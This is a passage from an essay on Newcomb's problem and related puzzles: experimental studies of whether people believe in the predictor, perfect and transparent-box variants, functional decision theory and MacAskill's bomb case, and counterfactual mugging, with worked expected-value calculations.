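Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also expect their actual choice to match the one they anticipate making, so if the AI has predicted the anticipated choice, it has predicted the actual one. They inferred this expectation by fitting mathematical models to participants' choices, without asking participants about it. A model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning did slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone.

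The participants' explanations were more varied. One said that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the only way to get the most money was to commit to the opaque box. Another thought the AI would see a cautious person and predict two boxes, so took only one to defy it. But if the AI had predicted two boxes, the opaque box was empty, so this plan could succeed only if the participant was wrong about the prediction. In the job story, one participant declined the other interview to avoid jeopardising an offer, although the decision in the story is already final.

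A version of Levi's problem could also arise with the accuracy question, because participants estimated only how often the AI would match the choice they had made. A two-boxer who thinks the AI predicts two boxes 62 per cent of the time, whoever is playing, would answer 62 per cent but have no reason to take one box.

An estimate of 62 per cent also combines the AI's accuracy with doubt about whether it can predict at all. One participant might be sure that the AI is right 62 per cent of the time. Another might think there is a 24 per cent chance that it is infallible and a 76 per cent chance that it is guessing. In the earlier formulas, *R* is 0.62 and *q* is 1 for the first participant, and *R* is 1 and *q* is 0.24 for the second. Both should make the same choice according to EDT, but only the second doubts that there is a genuine predictor.

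In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. In the second group, one-boxing became less common, but 31 per cent still took one box in the last round. Average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent.

Naito and Shirado take this as evidence that people can keep treating the AI as a predictor after it has repeatedly failed. However, some of those who took one box in the last round may have taken both boxes earlier and seen it predict correctly. And because participants didn't know that the predictions were fixed, some may have taken one box in the early rounds to get a better prediction later, which CDT can also recommend.

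### Stipulated outcomes in moral dilemmas

Psychologists have used moral dilemmas to study disbelief in stipulations more directly. In the footbridge case, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a bridge into its path. The author stipulates that the man's body will stop the trolley, but a reader may doubt this.

*Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. Even when participants were explicitly told that an action would have a particular outcome, they substituted their own estimates of how likely it was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

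Dilemmas are harder to compare if people doubt the outcomes they are told to accept. People are usually more willing to divert a trolley with a switch than to push someone in front of it, and philosophers often ask whether the difference lies in using a person as a means. But pushing someone may also seem less likely to work. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018) warns that an apparently moral difference between two cases may partly be a difference in how likely the outcomes seem. Even intention may affect moral judgments partly by changing these estimates.

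Shou and Song, in *Moral reasoning as probability reasoning*, found something similar with dilemmas modelled on the trolley and footbridge cases. Most participants could be sensitive to the probabilities of the outcomes, including many who had at first refused to do harm to save others. Shou and Song suggest that people may choose differently in different dilemmas partly because they estimate the probabilities differently, though this association doesn't prove that the estimates cause the choices.

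If readers of Newcomb's problem do the same thing, the effect depends on which premise they replace. At the usual stakes, lowering the predictor's accuracy from 99 to 70 per cent does not change what EDT recommends, but allowing a 1 in 500 chance that the choice can still affect the box reverses what CDT recommends. Nobody has shown that readers replace either premise. The moral experiments only show that people may not treat something as certain just because they are told it is.

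### What the polls leave out

The largest polls on Newcomb's problem asked people only what they would do. Johnson (2025) quotes the main results in *Newcomb's Paradox*. In a 2016 *Guardian* poll, 53.5 per cent of 31,854 votes were for one box. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39.0 per cent favoured two boxes, 31.2 per cent favoured one, and 30.2 per cent gave some other answer. The figures in an earlier PhilPapers survey were, in the same order, 31.4, 21.3 and 47.4 per cent.

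We can't tell from these numbers whether doubt about the premises causes the disagreement. A *Guardian* reader who voted for both boxes may have accepted the dominance argument or thought the predictor was a fraud, and one who voted for one box may have followed EDT or, like mwengler, suspected a conjuring trick. Among the philosophers, the "other" group includes people who were undecided or didn't know the puzzle, so its size doesn't show how many rejected the premises. Gardner's readers explained their answers, so Nozick could count those who rejected the premises.

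The difference between the polls is also weak evidence about whether disbelief in the predictor is the main reason people take both boxes. If it were, one might expect philosophers to take one box more often than newspaper readers, because they have more practice at accepting strange premises. They take one box less often, but they have also read more arguments for CDT, which could easily outweigh any effect of that practice.

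*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* suggests that LessWrong readers might take one box because they are unsure which decision theory is correct and are willing to give up $1,000 in case evidential decision theory is right. In a poll it describes, most LessWrong respondents were at least 99 per cent confident in one-boxing, which counts against this idea. But someone can be certain that one-boxing is right in the thought experiment while doubting that such a predictor could exist.

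### What a decisive experiment would measure

In a better experiment, participants would estimate three probabilities: that the money is in the opaque box if they take only that box, that it is there if they take both, and that their choice can still change what is in the box. EDT uses the difference between the first two estimates, and CDT uses the third, the credence *c*. Because answering these questions can change how people think about the puzzle, half the participants should answer them before choosing and half afterwards.

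The experimenters could also use a real predictor. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) predicted people's choices with 73 per cent accuracy from how they moved a computer mouse. In a new experiment, the experimenters would have to fix each prediction before the participant started to deliberate, and report the predictor's accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers.

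Suppose the predictor was right 73 per cent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, and that the opaque box held $10 or nothing and the clear box held $2. Under EDT, one-boxing would be worth $7.30 and two-boxing $4.70. CDT would recommend taking both boxes unless *c* was above 20 per cent, so a slight suspicion of trickery wouldn't change its recommendation. Participants could keep the sealed opaque box on their laps to make even that suspicion unlikely.

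Some participants would see the predictor's record, and others would be told to assume that the predictor is 73 per cent accurate. If the second group took one box less often and gave lower estimates of the gap, that would suggest they hadn't fully accepted the stipulation. A third group would face a random device instead of a predictor, to show how many people take one box for no good reason.

The experimenters could then raise the amount in the clear box until each person switched to taking both, as *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* proposes. Someone who follows EDT and believes the 73 per cent figure should switch at $4.60, the gap of 0.46 multiplied by $10. Someone who follows CDT and is sure that her choice can't affect the box should take both even if the clear box holds only one cent. If people with the same beliefs about the predictor and the box still switched at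 very different amounts, doubt about the premises couldn't explain their disagreement.

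## Perfect predictors and visible boxes

Any predictor in a laboratory will make some mistakes, but a thought experiment can include one who never does. Some philosophers think that even the step from 99 per cent accuracy to 100 per cent changes what you should do. Both boxes can also be transparent, so that you know what each choice will get you.

### When a mismatch is impossible

If the predictor can't be wrong, two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem disappear:

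| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| You take both boxes | Impossible | $1,000 |

EDT needs no adjustment and still recommends taking one box. The dominance argument is harder to defend, because it compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed, and each comparison now includes an outcome that can't happen.

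Two-boxers can answer that their argument was about what *would* happen if you chose differently. Suppose you take one box and find the million. If you had taken both, would you have left with $1,001,000, or would the opaque box have been empty? David Lewis kept the past fixed when he answered such questions, so he thought you would have had the extra $1,000. Horgan argued in 1981 that Newcomb's problem calls for "backtracking", or letting the past vary with the choice. On this approach, if you had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. We sometimes reason this way in ordinary life, as when we say that if the grass were wet, it would have rained overnight. In *Critical Notice* (2001), a review of a book by Jordan Howard Sobel, Fischer considers this dispute a standoff.

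Horgan also argued from what the chooser has the power to do. If the predictor is infallible, you know that your choice will match the prediction, so you have no power to make her wrong. You can take both boxes and get $1,000, or take one and get $1,000,000. But Horgan saw that two-boxers have a parallel argument. If the box is full, you have the power to get either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and if it is empty, either nothing or $1,000. Either way, you do better by taking both. The two sides disagree about whether to hold fixed the match or the contents of the box, which is the disagreement about backtracking again. Horgan favoured one-boxing but could not show that it was the only rational choice.

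Someone can reject the dominance principle and still take both boxes. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the dominance principle in the usual two-box argument is false. They defend two-boxing with a different principle that connects rational choice with getting the most actual value.

### Never wrong, certainly right, unable to be wrong

"Perfect" can mean that the predictor never makes a mistake, that you are certain her prediction is correct, or that she *couldn't* make a mistake. Someone who calls only three coin tosses in her life and gets them all right never makes a mistake, but she is just lucky, and nobody has reason to be certain of her calls beforehand. An author could also stipulate that you are certain today's prediction is correct, even though it is correct only by luck.

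Fischer calls a predictor "inerrant" if she is in fact always right but could have been wrong, and "infallible" if she could not have been wrong. He would take both boxes if the predictor were inerrant and one if she were infallible. He avoids the question of backtracking by assuming that you can only bring about futures that continue the actual past.

Suppose the predictor is inerrant and the million is in the box. Given that past, you could take one box or both, and you would get $1,000 more by taking both. The same holds if the box is empty. But if an infallible predictor has forecast one-boxing, you can only take one box, so there is no alternative to compare it with. You don't know which future is open to you. Fischer thinks you should therefore ask which future would leave you better off, and choose one box.

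Sobel agreed about the inerrant predictor but called Fischer's advice about the infallible one strange, since a person with only one possible action has no choice to make. He compared this person's situation to standing before two doors with a different prize behind each, knowing that one is sealed. You can wonder which door you will leave by and hope it is the one with the better prize, but Sobel thought you couldn't deliberate about which to use. He added that on Fischer's own principle, whatever you do is the only thing you could have done, so it is rational by default.

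Fischer replied that you can *make* a choice without *having* one. Even if you know that one door is sealed, you can consider which prize you have more reason to want and choose the door with that prize. This seems right, because you don't know which door is sealed and may as well work out which one to try.

But the reply makes it harder to explain why the inerrant predictor is different. If you are certain that she is right today, you are also certain that you will leave with $1,000,000 if you take one box and $1,000 if you take both, just as with the infallible predictor. The only difference is that she could in principle be wrong, although you are sure she isn't. Fischer needs to explain why a possibility you give no credence should cost you $999,000.

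### Ahmed's argument against treating infallibility as special

Papers devoted to the perfect predictor appeared well before this exchange, including Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988). In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) argues that infallibility should make no difference. He grants that the opposite view is intuitively attractive, but claims that it is irrational and results from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

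The expected values support his claim that it is irrational. Under EDT, raising the predictor's accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent increases the advantage of one-boxing by $20,000, and so does raising it from 99 to 100. Under CDT, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 at every accuracy, provided that your choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Neither theory treats the last percentage point differently from the one before it, so someone who would take both boxes at 99 per cent and one at 100 needs a different theory to justify the switch.

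Ahmed cites a 1953 paper on risk by the economist Maurice Allais, so the illusion Ahmed has in mind may be the certainty effect, people's tendency to give too much weight to the difference between very likely and certain. In Allais's best-known example, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But the second decision is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options. People seem to care much more about the 1 per cent risk when they could avoid risk altogether.

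Ahmed uses "infallible" to mean that the predictor is certainly correct in fact, which is weaker than Fischer's definition. Fischer could therefore agree that certainty makes no difference but insist that necessity does. He would still have to explain why necessity should matter to someone who is already certain that the predictor is correct.

Under Neal's argument about simulation, a perfect predictor isn't a special case either, because a follower of CDT already has a reason to take one box when the predictor is 99.99 per cent accurate.

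### Whether evidence could justify certainty

Infallibility raises a problem for the estimated reading that high accuracy doesn't, because no finite record can justify a credence of 1.

For example, suppose you think it equally likely that a predictor is infallible and that she makes, on average, one mistake in every trillion predictions. You then watch her make a million correct predictions. An infallible predictor would certainly produce this record, and the fallible one would produce it with a probability of about 0.999999. Your credence that she is infallible should therefore rise from 50 per cent to about 50.000025 per cent. A longer record would raise it further, but could never reduce the probability that she is fallible to zero.

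Knowing how she works doesn't fully solve the problem either. If she ran an exact copy of a deterministic mind on the same inputs, a mismatch would be impossible. But you would have to be certain that your mind is deterministic, that the copy is exact and that nobody made a mistake setting up the machine.

Some people think a rational person can be certain about facts. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that whether you can have credence 1 in a factual claim depends on what counts as evidence, because anything that is part of your evidence has credence 1. If what you see counts as evidence, you can be certain that there is a stack of money in front of you. It is much harder to see how anyone's evidence could include "this predictor could never be wrong". So a thought experiment can stipulate that a predictor is infallible, but a chooser who has to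 estimate its reliability can give only some credence to that.

### Seeing what is in the boxes

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent, so you can see whether the million is there before you choose. The predictor still puts it there only if she expects you to take that box alone. A policy for this puzzle has to say what you will do if you see the million and what you will do if you don't, which gives four policies. An infallible predictor can't show every chooser every box:

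| If you see the million | If you see an empty box | What an infallible predictor could show you |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Only the million |
| Take both | Take both | Only an empty box |
| Take one | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take one | Neither |

If you always take one box, the predictor can only predict one-boxing, so you will see the million. If you always take both, she can only predict two-boxing, so you will see an empty box. Someone who takes one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box will prove her right whatever she predicts, so either prediction fits the story. Someone with the reverse policy will prove her wrong whatever she predicts, so an infallible predictor can't offer this person the game.

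If we stipulate that the predictor is infallible and that you are looking at the million, it follows that you will take one box. The same problem arises with the infallible Omega who announces that you will give it $5. You can still ask whether people who take one box are rational, but you can't consistently imagine being in their place and taking both.

Part of the problem goes away if the predictor forecasts only what you would do *if you saw the million*, and puts the million in the box if she expects you to take just that box. Each of the four policies then leads to a definite result. People who would take one box on seeing the million get it. Anyone who would take both sees an empty box, and leaves with $1,000 if they then take both boxes or nothing if they take only the empty one.

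Allowing the predictor to make mistakes solves the rest. Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time, and 1,000 people who would take one box on seeing the million play against 1,000 who would take both. On average, 990 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers will see it. Seeing the million and taking both boxes is therefore possible but rare.

Before looking, you would prefer the one-boxing policy, which is to take one box if you see the million and both if you don't. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, compared with 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for always taking both. But once you see the million, taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000. CDT and EDT then agree that you should take both, because you can already see what's in the boxes and your choice gives you no further evidence about it.

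The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this result. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes and irrational to take only one, although almost everyone who takes one gets a million dollars and most people who take both get $1,000. Others think a theory that leads to such poor outcomes must be mistaken.

On the estimated reading, seeing the million is also evidence about the predictor, and what you should conclude from it depends on which choice you expect to make. Suppose you are sure that you always take both boxes. You are 99 per cent confident that the predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise think she is a fraud who fills the box on a coin toss. A genuine predictor would show you the million with probability 0.001, and a fraud with probability 0.5. If you see it, your credence that she is genuine should therefore fall from 99 per cent to about 17 per cent. If you were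 instead sure that you take one box on seeing the million, your credence should rise slightly, to about 99.5 per cent.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) partly to recommend one-boxing in cases like this. FDT treats your way of deciding as a function, or procedure, that turns what you know into a choice. It recommends the choice that would have the best results if your procedure produced it, counting the results everywhere the procedure runs.

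*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post in defence of the theory, explains this with a calculator. You can predict what a calculator will show for 34 + 42 by doing the addition yourself. You and the calculator will both get 76 because you are computing the same function, even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". If a predictor forecasts your choice by working through your decision procedure, her prediction depends on that procedure just as your choice does.

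MacAskill compares FDT with its rivals by writing them in the same form. All three calculate the value of an act *A* by adding up the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state of the world, *S*, that would lead to it:

Value of *A* = Σ probability of *S* × value of doing *A* in *S*

EDT uses the probability of *S* given that you do *A*. CDT uses a probability that reflects only what you can cause by doing *A*. FDT uses the probability that *S* would occur if your decision procedure produced *A*. When the boxes are transparent, the predictor has worked out what your procedure does when you see the million. If your procedure produced "take one", she would almost certainly have put the million there, so FDT recommends taking only one box even when you can see the million.

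FDT ignores correlations that don't depend on your decision procedure. It allows the son in Nozick's example to become an academic, because his gene isn't computing what he will decide. A large part of FDT's appeal is that it recommends one-boxing without telling people to refuse careers just because refusing would be good news.

It also means that FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their decision procedure. For instance, the predictor might only check where you are from, because Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. On the most natural interpretation, FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both. The same would presumably apply to Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal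 of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on whether the predictor simulates you or checks your nationality.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out the sum and then flips the sign of the result. If people there use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, it does the same thing as ours. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. A defender of FDT could reply that we can usually tell whether a machine is adding. But MacAskill is right that the theory is incomplete without an account of what would be different if a procedure gave another answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call finding one an open problem.

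### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT uses a case where the prediction is visible. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. If you take Left, a live bomb inside it will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she left it empty. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

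If you take the bomb as given, the decision is easy, because Right costs you $100 and Left burns you to death. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if your procedure produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

MacAskill uses the case to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know exactly what you will get from each option, you should choose the option that gets you the most. You don't need a theory of expected value to do this, because nothing is uncertain. He adds that a similar principle could require only near certainty.

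The calculation looks very different if you make it before the prediction. Suppose the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb. If your policy is to take Right, she will almost certainly put the bomb in Left and you will have to pay $100. If your policy is to take Left, she will almost certainly leave it empty, and you will die only if she makes a mistake. If *D* is the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as your life, the expected loss from this policy is *D*/10²⁴. It is the better policy when

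*D* < $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

This is about as much as the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size. People accept far greater risks for much less than $100, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop. So almost anyone who puts a finite price on their life should prefer, beforehand, to be someone who would take Left, but should be desperate to take Right once they see the bomb.

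The case is less definite if the predictor only forecasts which box you will take. Someone who takes Right on seeing a bomb and Left on seeing an empty box would then make either prediction correct. If she predicted Left for such people, they would pay nothing and never take a box with a bomb, so nobody would need a policy of taking the bomb. MacAskill's story requires her to have simulated you looking at a bomb, although he doesn't say so.

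It also requires her to be fallible. If she couldn't be wrong, the presence of the bomb would mean that you will take Right, so nobody could see it and take Left. With an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴, someone can see the bomb and take Left, but only if she was wrong about them.

### How defenders of the theory reply

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* accepts that FDT recommends Left, but denies that you would be taking it knowing that you will die. It relies on the same idea as Neal's argument for one-boxing, that you can't tell whether you are the predictor's simulation. If you are, taking Left harms nobody and causes the predictor to leave the bomb out of Left.

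The post compares this to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take the box, because its expected value is $4,950. Asking whether to take it "if the coin landed tails" is pointless, since you can't tell how it landed. The post argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake by asking what you should do given that the bomb is real.

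In the bomb case, though, even odds are nowhere near enough. Let *s* be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose you care only about what happens to the real person. Taking Left saves that person $100 if you are the simulation and costs a life if you aren't, so it is worth it only when

*s* × $100 > (1 − *s*) × *D*

If *s* is ½, you would have to value your life at less than $100. If you value it at $10 million, *s* has to be above 99.999 per cent.

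A defender can try to justify such a high credence. If you are someone who takes Left, the simulation sees a bomb every time, but the real person sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases, so if you see a bomb, you should be almost certain that you are the simulation. If you are someone who takes Right, both see a bomb, and you are equally likely to be either. The argument therefore shows that someone who already expects to take Left could be consistent, but it gives someone who expects to take Right no reason to change.

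A commenter on the post raised a simpler difficulty. Suppose the predictor analyses your brain instead of simulating you. FDT still seems to recommend Left, but you can no longer be a simulated copy, so you have no reason to doubt that the bomb is real. Another participant answered that FDT doesn't depend on the possibility of being a simulation. That is a fair description of the theory, but the post relies on that possibility to explain why taking Left isn't suicidal.

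Other commenters traced the problem to the note. If you can read the prediction before you choose, you can decide to do the opposite, as in the last row of the table for the transparent boxes. A predictor who always left truthful notes would be wrong about everyone who did this, so she couldn't have an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴ with them. One commenter also pointed out that a policy has to cover every note you might see. You could find no note, a "Left" note or a "Right" note, so there are eight policies to compare, and MacAskill compared only two. On this commenter's analysis, FDT recommends Right under most assumptions about when notes appear and how often they are true. This criticism shows that the story is underspecified, but an author could fill in the details so that FDT recommends Left again.

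*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendation but presents it in a less shocking way. It suggests that people who take Left are cooperating with their past selves, a consideration separate from those decision theory usually covers. Keeping a costly promise is a familiar reason to accept a worse outcome that you can see coming. But in MacAskill's story you never made a promise, so you would be keeping a commitment that you only would have wanted to make. Most people would also forgive someone for breaking a $100 promise to avoid burning to death.

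All these replies take the predictor's error rate as given. Nobody could learn that rate from a track record, because a predictor making a million predictions every second since the big bang would still have made fewer than 10²⁴. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the note's writer is a murderer who puts a bomb in Left for everybody. If you value your life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about $1,000, compared with $100 for taking Right. You should therefore prefer Right even before the prediction, and FDT recommends it too. A commenter on the post in defence of FDT found this version boring because a tiny doubt about the set-up makes Right the better choice.

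## Counterfactual mugging: which facts are kept when a policy is chosen

In counterfactual mugging, as in the bomb case, the policy you would prefer beforehand conflicts with the choice that looks best afterwards, but only $100 is at stake. People who pay Omega choose as they would have chosen before the coin landed, so they ignore how it landed. They still use other facts they know, and it is hard to say why they should ignore the coin's result but not those other facts.

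### Nesov's case

The puzzle comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega asks you for $100 because a fair coin has landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay after tails. You know that Omega is completely honest and can work out what you would do even in situations that never arise.

Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. Paying has no other effect, and you will never meet Omega again, so you can't earn a better offer next time. You also can't assume that a copy of you is collecting the $10,000 somewhere else. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, a random event can have every possible outcome, each in its own branch of reality, but Nesov stipulates that this coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

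Now imagine choosing a policy before the toss. If you would refuse after tails, no money ever changes hands and your expected gain is zero. If you would pay, you lose $100 after tails and gain $10,000 after heads:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

If Omega predicts correctly with probability *R* whichever policy you have, paying is the better policy when *R* is above 0.505, so Omega doesn't have to be perfect. EDT has the same threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when one prize is 100 times the other.

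But someone who takes the result of the toss into account assigns heads a probability of zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. CDT recommends refusing because paying has no good effects. EDT also recommends refusing, because paying is no evidence of heads when you already know the coin landed tails.

Nesov points out that if you had heard about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. Refusing would then have cost more than paying, so you would have paid even under CDT. But you hear about the deal only after the toss, when it is too late to sign. Schwarz thinks such contracts matter because they take the decision away from you. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that ideally rational people who knew about Newcomb's problem before the prediction would bind themselves to one-boxing. When the time came, he says, they would be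 carrying out a plan and not making a decision. A person who meets Nesov's Omega has not made such a plan.

One commenter tried to make paying seem more natural with a lottery story. Two tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000, and your friend Bob buys one for you for $100 while you are out. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most of us would probably pay him. But others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to protect. Also, Omega would have withheld the prize from someone who wouldn't pay, and it is unclear whether Bob would have done the same to a friend who wouldn't have repaid him.

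### Gods and beggars

In 2007, before Nesov, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar case from Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. She can give the beggar a penny or keep it. The god gives her a gold coin, but only if she would have given a penny to a beggar that day.

Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions to maximise your expected utility as you see things now, and then stick to the plan. If a fraction *g* of strangers are gods, being generous earns a selfish traveller *g* gold coins a day on average and costs her 1 − *g* pennies. The rule therefore recommends giving unless gods are very rare, even though she seems to have no reason to give when she meets a beggar.

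Korff added that if people could get food only in this way, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. His travellers can learn from experience that gods exist, how common they are and whom they reward. Someone who meets Nesov's Omega may know that it is honest, but she learns about the deal and the result of the toss in the same conversation.

### What the calculation leaves in

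To get an expected value of $4,950, you have to ignore Omega's statement that the coin landed tails and give heads a probability of one half. But you also have to be certain that Omega exists and makes this offer, which you learned only because Omega turned up and told you about it.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on how far updateless reasoning should go, says that people who apply UDT to a puzzle generally assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the puzzle. For Newcomb's problem, they can take these probabilities straight from the description. For counterfactual mugging, the description often includes the fact that the coin landed tails, so they have to work backwards to a prior in which heads and tails were equally likely. The essay treats this step as extremely important, and suggests that people who write puzzles could remove the ambiguity about the prior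 by stating it as part of the problem.

Nesov's readers ran into the same difficulty in 2009. One of them would not commit to paying, because there could just as easily be a being that rewards people for refusing Omega. Another answered that once Omega appears, the probability that it exists is about 1, while the other being remains extremely unlikely. This commenter wrote that "existence of Omega is given" in this problem, and compared it to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which an eccentric billionaire offers you money if you intend to drink a toxin. Kavka's puzzle is about what we would do if we met such a billionaire, even though we don't expect to.

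A commenter replied, "But you aren't supposed to be updating." UDT tells you to choose your policy from your prior, which doesn't include the discovery that you have met Omega. The commenter saw only two possibilities. If you judge from before you knew which being you would face, you can't use the fact that it turned out to be Omega. If you use what you know now, you also know that the coin landed tails, and you should keep your money. The commenter thought it obviously wrong to use an old prior when you have a newer, better-informed credence.

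Another commenter explained that an updateless person can still act differently in different circumstances. Your policy can include one instruction for meeting Omega and another for meeting somebody else, and you need to know whom you've met to follow the right one. The commenter added that meeting Omega is more probable than meeting Omega while a hostile being secretly watches, so Omega should largely determine what you do.

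The point about instructions is correct, but when you see Omega, you learn only which instruction applies, not which was best to adopt. That depends on how likely the various beings were in the first place. Comparing the probabilities doesn't settle it either, since the other being might reward or punish you in a world where Omega never appears. One commenter worked through the possible policies, found that the best one depends on which beings you are likely to meet, and called the usual explanations of why UDT pays "incomplete and misleading".

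### Three places to start

The advice changes with how much you set aside when you choose a policy:

| What you set aside | Expected gain from a policy of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$100 | Refuse |
| How the coin landed | $4,950 | Pay |
| How the coin landed, and that Omega exists and makes this offer | $4,950 × your prior credence that Omega would make the offer, plus or minus the effects of other beings | Depends on the other beings |

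If Omega were the only agent that could respond to your policy, you should still choose to pay even after setting aside the fact that Omega exists. Suppose your prior credence that Omega would make you this offer was one in a billion. A policy of paying would then have an expected gain of about $0.000005. This is tiny but positive, and the policy costs you nothing if Omega never comes.

Almost any other possibility in your prior could outweigh $0.000005, such as Nomega or an impostor who preys on people with this policy. If you are certain that Omega exists, you can ignore these possibilities because their expected effect is small compared with $4,950.

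A reader who accepts Omega as part of the story can set aside only the result of the coin toss when choosing a policy. But if Omega's existence has to be estimated from evidence, the chooser learned of Omega's offer just as she learned the result of the toss, and she needs a reason to set aside the result while keeping the offer.

### Reasons for keeping Omega

Nesov says that Omega exists and is honest, and he also says that the coin landed tails. If you had to keep every fact he gives you when choosing a policy, you would have to keep the tails result and refuse to pay. So keeping Omega's existence and honesty needs a reason beyond the fact that doubting them would change the puzzle.

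Omega's existence and the coin's result play different roles in the deal. The offer covers both heads and tails, and the two cases differ only in how the coin landed. Omega exists in both, so keeping it in the calculation doesn't favour either. This explains well why someone comparing heads with tails should keep Omega. It doesn't explain why she should compare only those two cases, when her policy might also matter in many possible worlds without Omega.

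Taking Omega's existence as given also makes the problem small enough to solve. With one coin and one being, you can compare two policies by working out two payoffs for each. Otherwise you would need a probability for every being that might care what you would do in an imaginary situation, and nobody knows how to list them all. A person standing in front of Omega has limited time, so she also has some reason to simplify. But the possibilities she leaves out aren't less important because they are hard to count, and they might matter more than the ones she keeps.

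The strongest reason is that Nesov wanted to know whether you should pay for a benefit that you would have received only if things had gone differently. Readers who refuse because they doubt Omega haven't answered that question. In the thread, when a commenter replaced the $100 payment with the murder of 15 people, someone replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such a request from Omega. Another commenter pointed out that the same is presumably true of meeting Omega at all. A third called the reply a dodge and asked what you should do if you weren't insane.

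All this gives the analyst, but not the chooser, a reason to keep Omega. The chooser doesn't know she is in a thought experiment, so making the experiment cleaner can't be her reason for believing in Omega.

She would have a reason of her own to pay if she had once known about Omega without knowing how the coin would land. Suppose Omega explains the deal to her on Monday and tosses the coin on Tuesday. On Monday she can expect to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. If she pays on Tuesday, she is following a plan that was good on the evidence she had the day before. A commenter drew this distinction in 2009, between what you would commit to if you heard about the toss beforehand and what you would do if you first heard about it afterwards.

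More background could give her the same kind of reason. Another commenter suggested imagining a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept promises of this type. Someone who grew up there would have known about Omega's deals for years before her own coin landed. Authors often add such details to persuade readers who resist a hypothetical. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* takes them more seriously than that, because a real agent has to learn somehow which decision problem it is facing.

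The argument that you might be the predictor's simulation also applies here, and it doesn't require you to ignore anything you know. After heads, Omega could find out what you would do after tails by simulating you and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails, so hearing "tails" doesn't prove that the real coin did. If you have even odds of being the simulation and care only about what the real person gets, CDT values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, which is $4,950 again. But one commenter noted that Omega may not need a simulation, because it might only have to check which decision theory you follow. You would then know that you are the real person and that the coin really landed tails.

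### A marble in an urn

Even people who are certain that Omega exists can disagree about which facts to start from when choosing a policy. MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the coin with an urn that contains either a red marble or a blue one. Omega looks inside. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 utilons, which are units of how much you value an outcome. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 utilons if you would have paid had it been blue.

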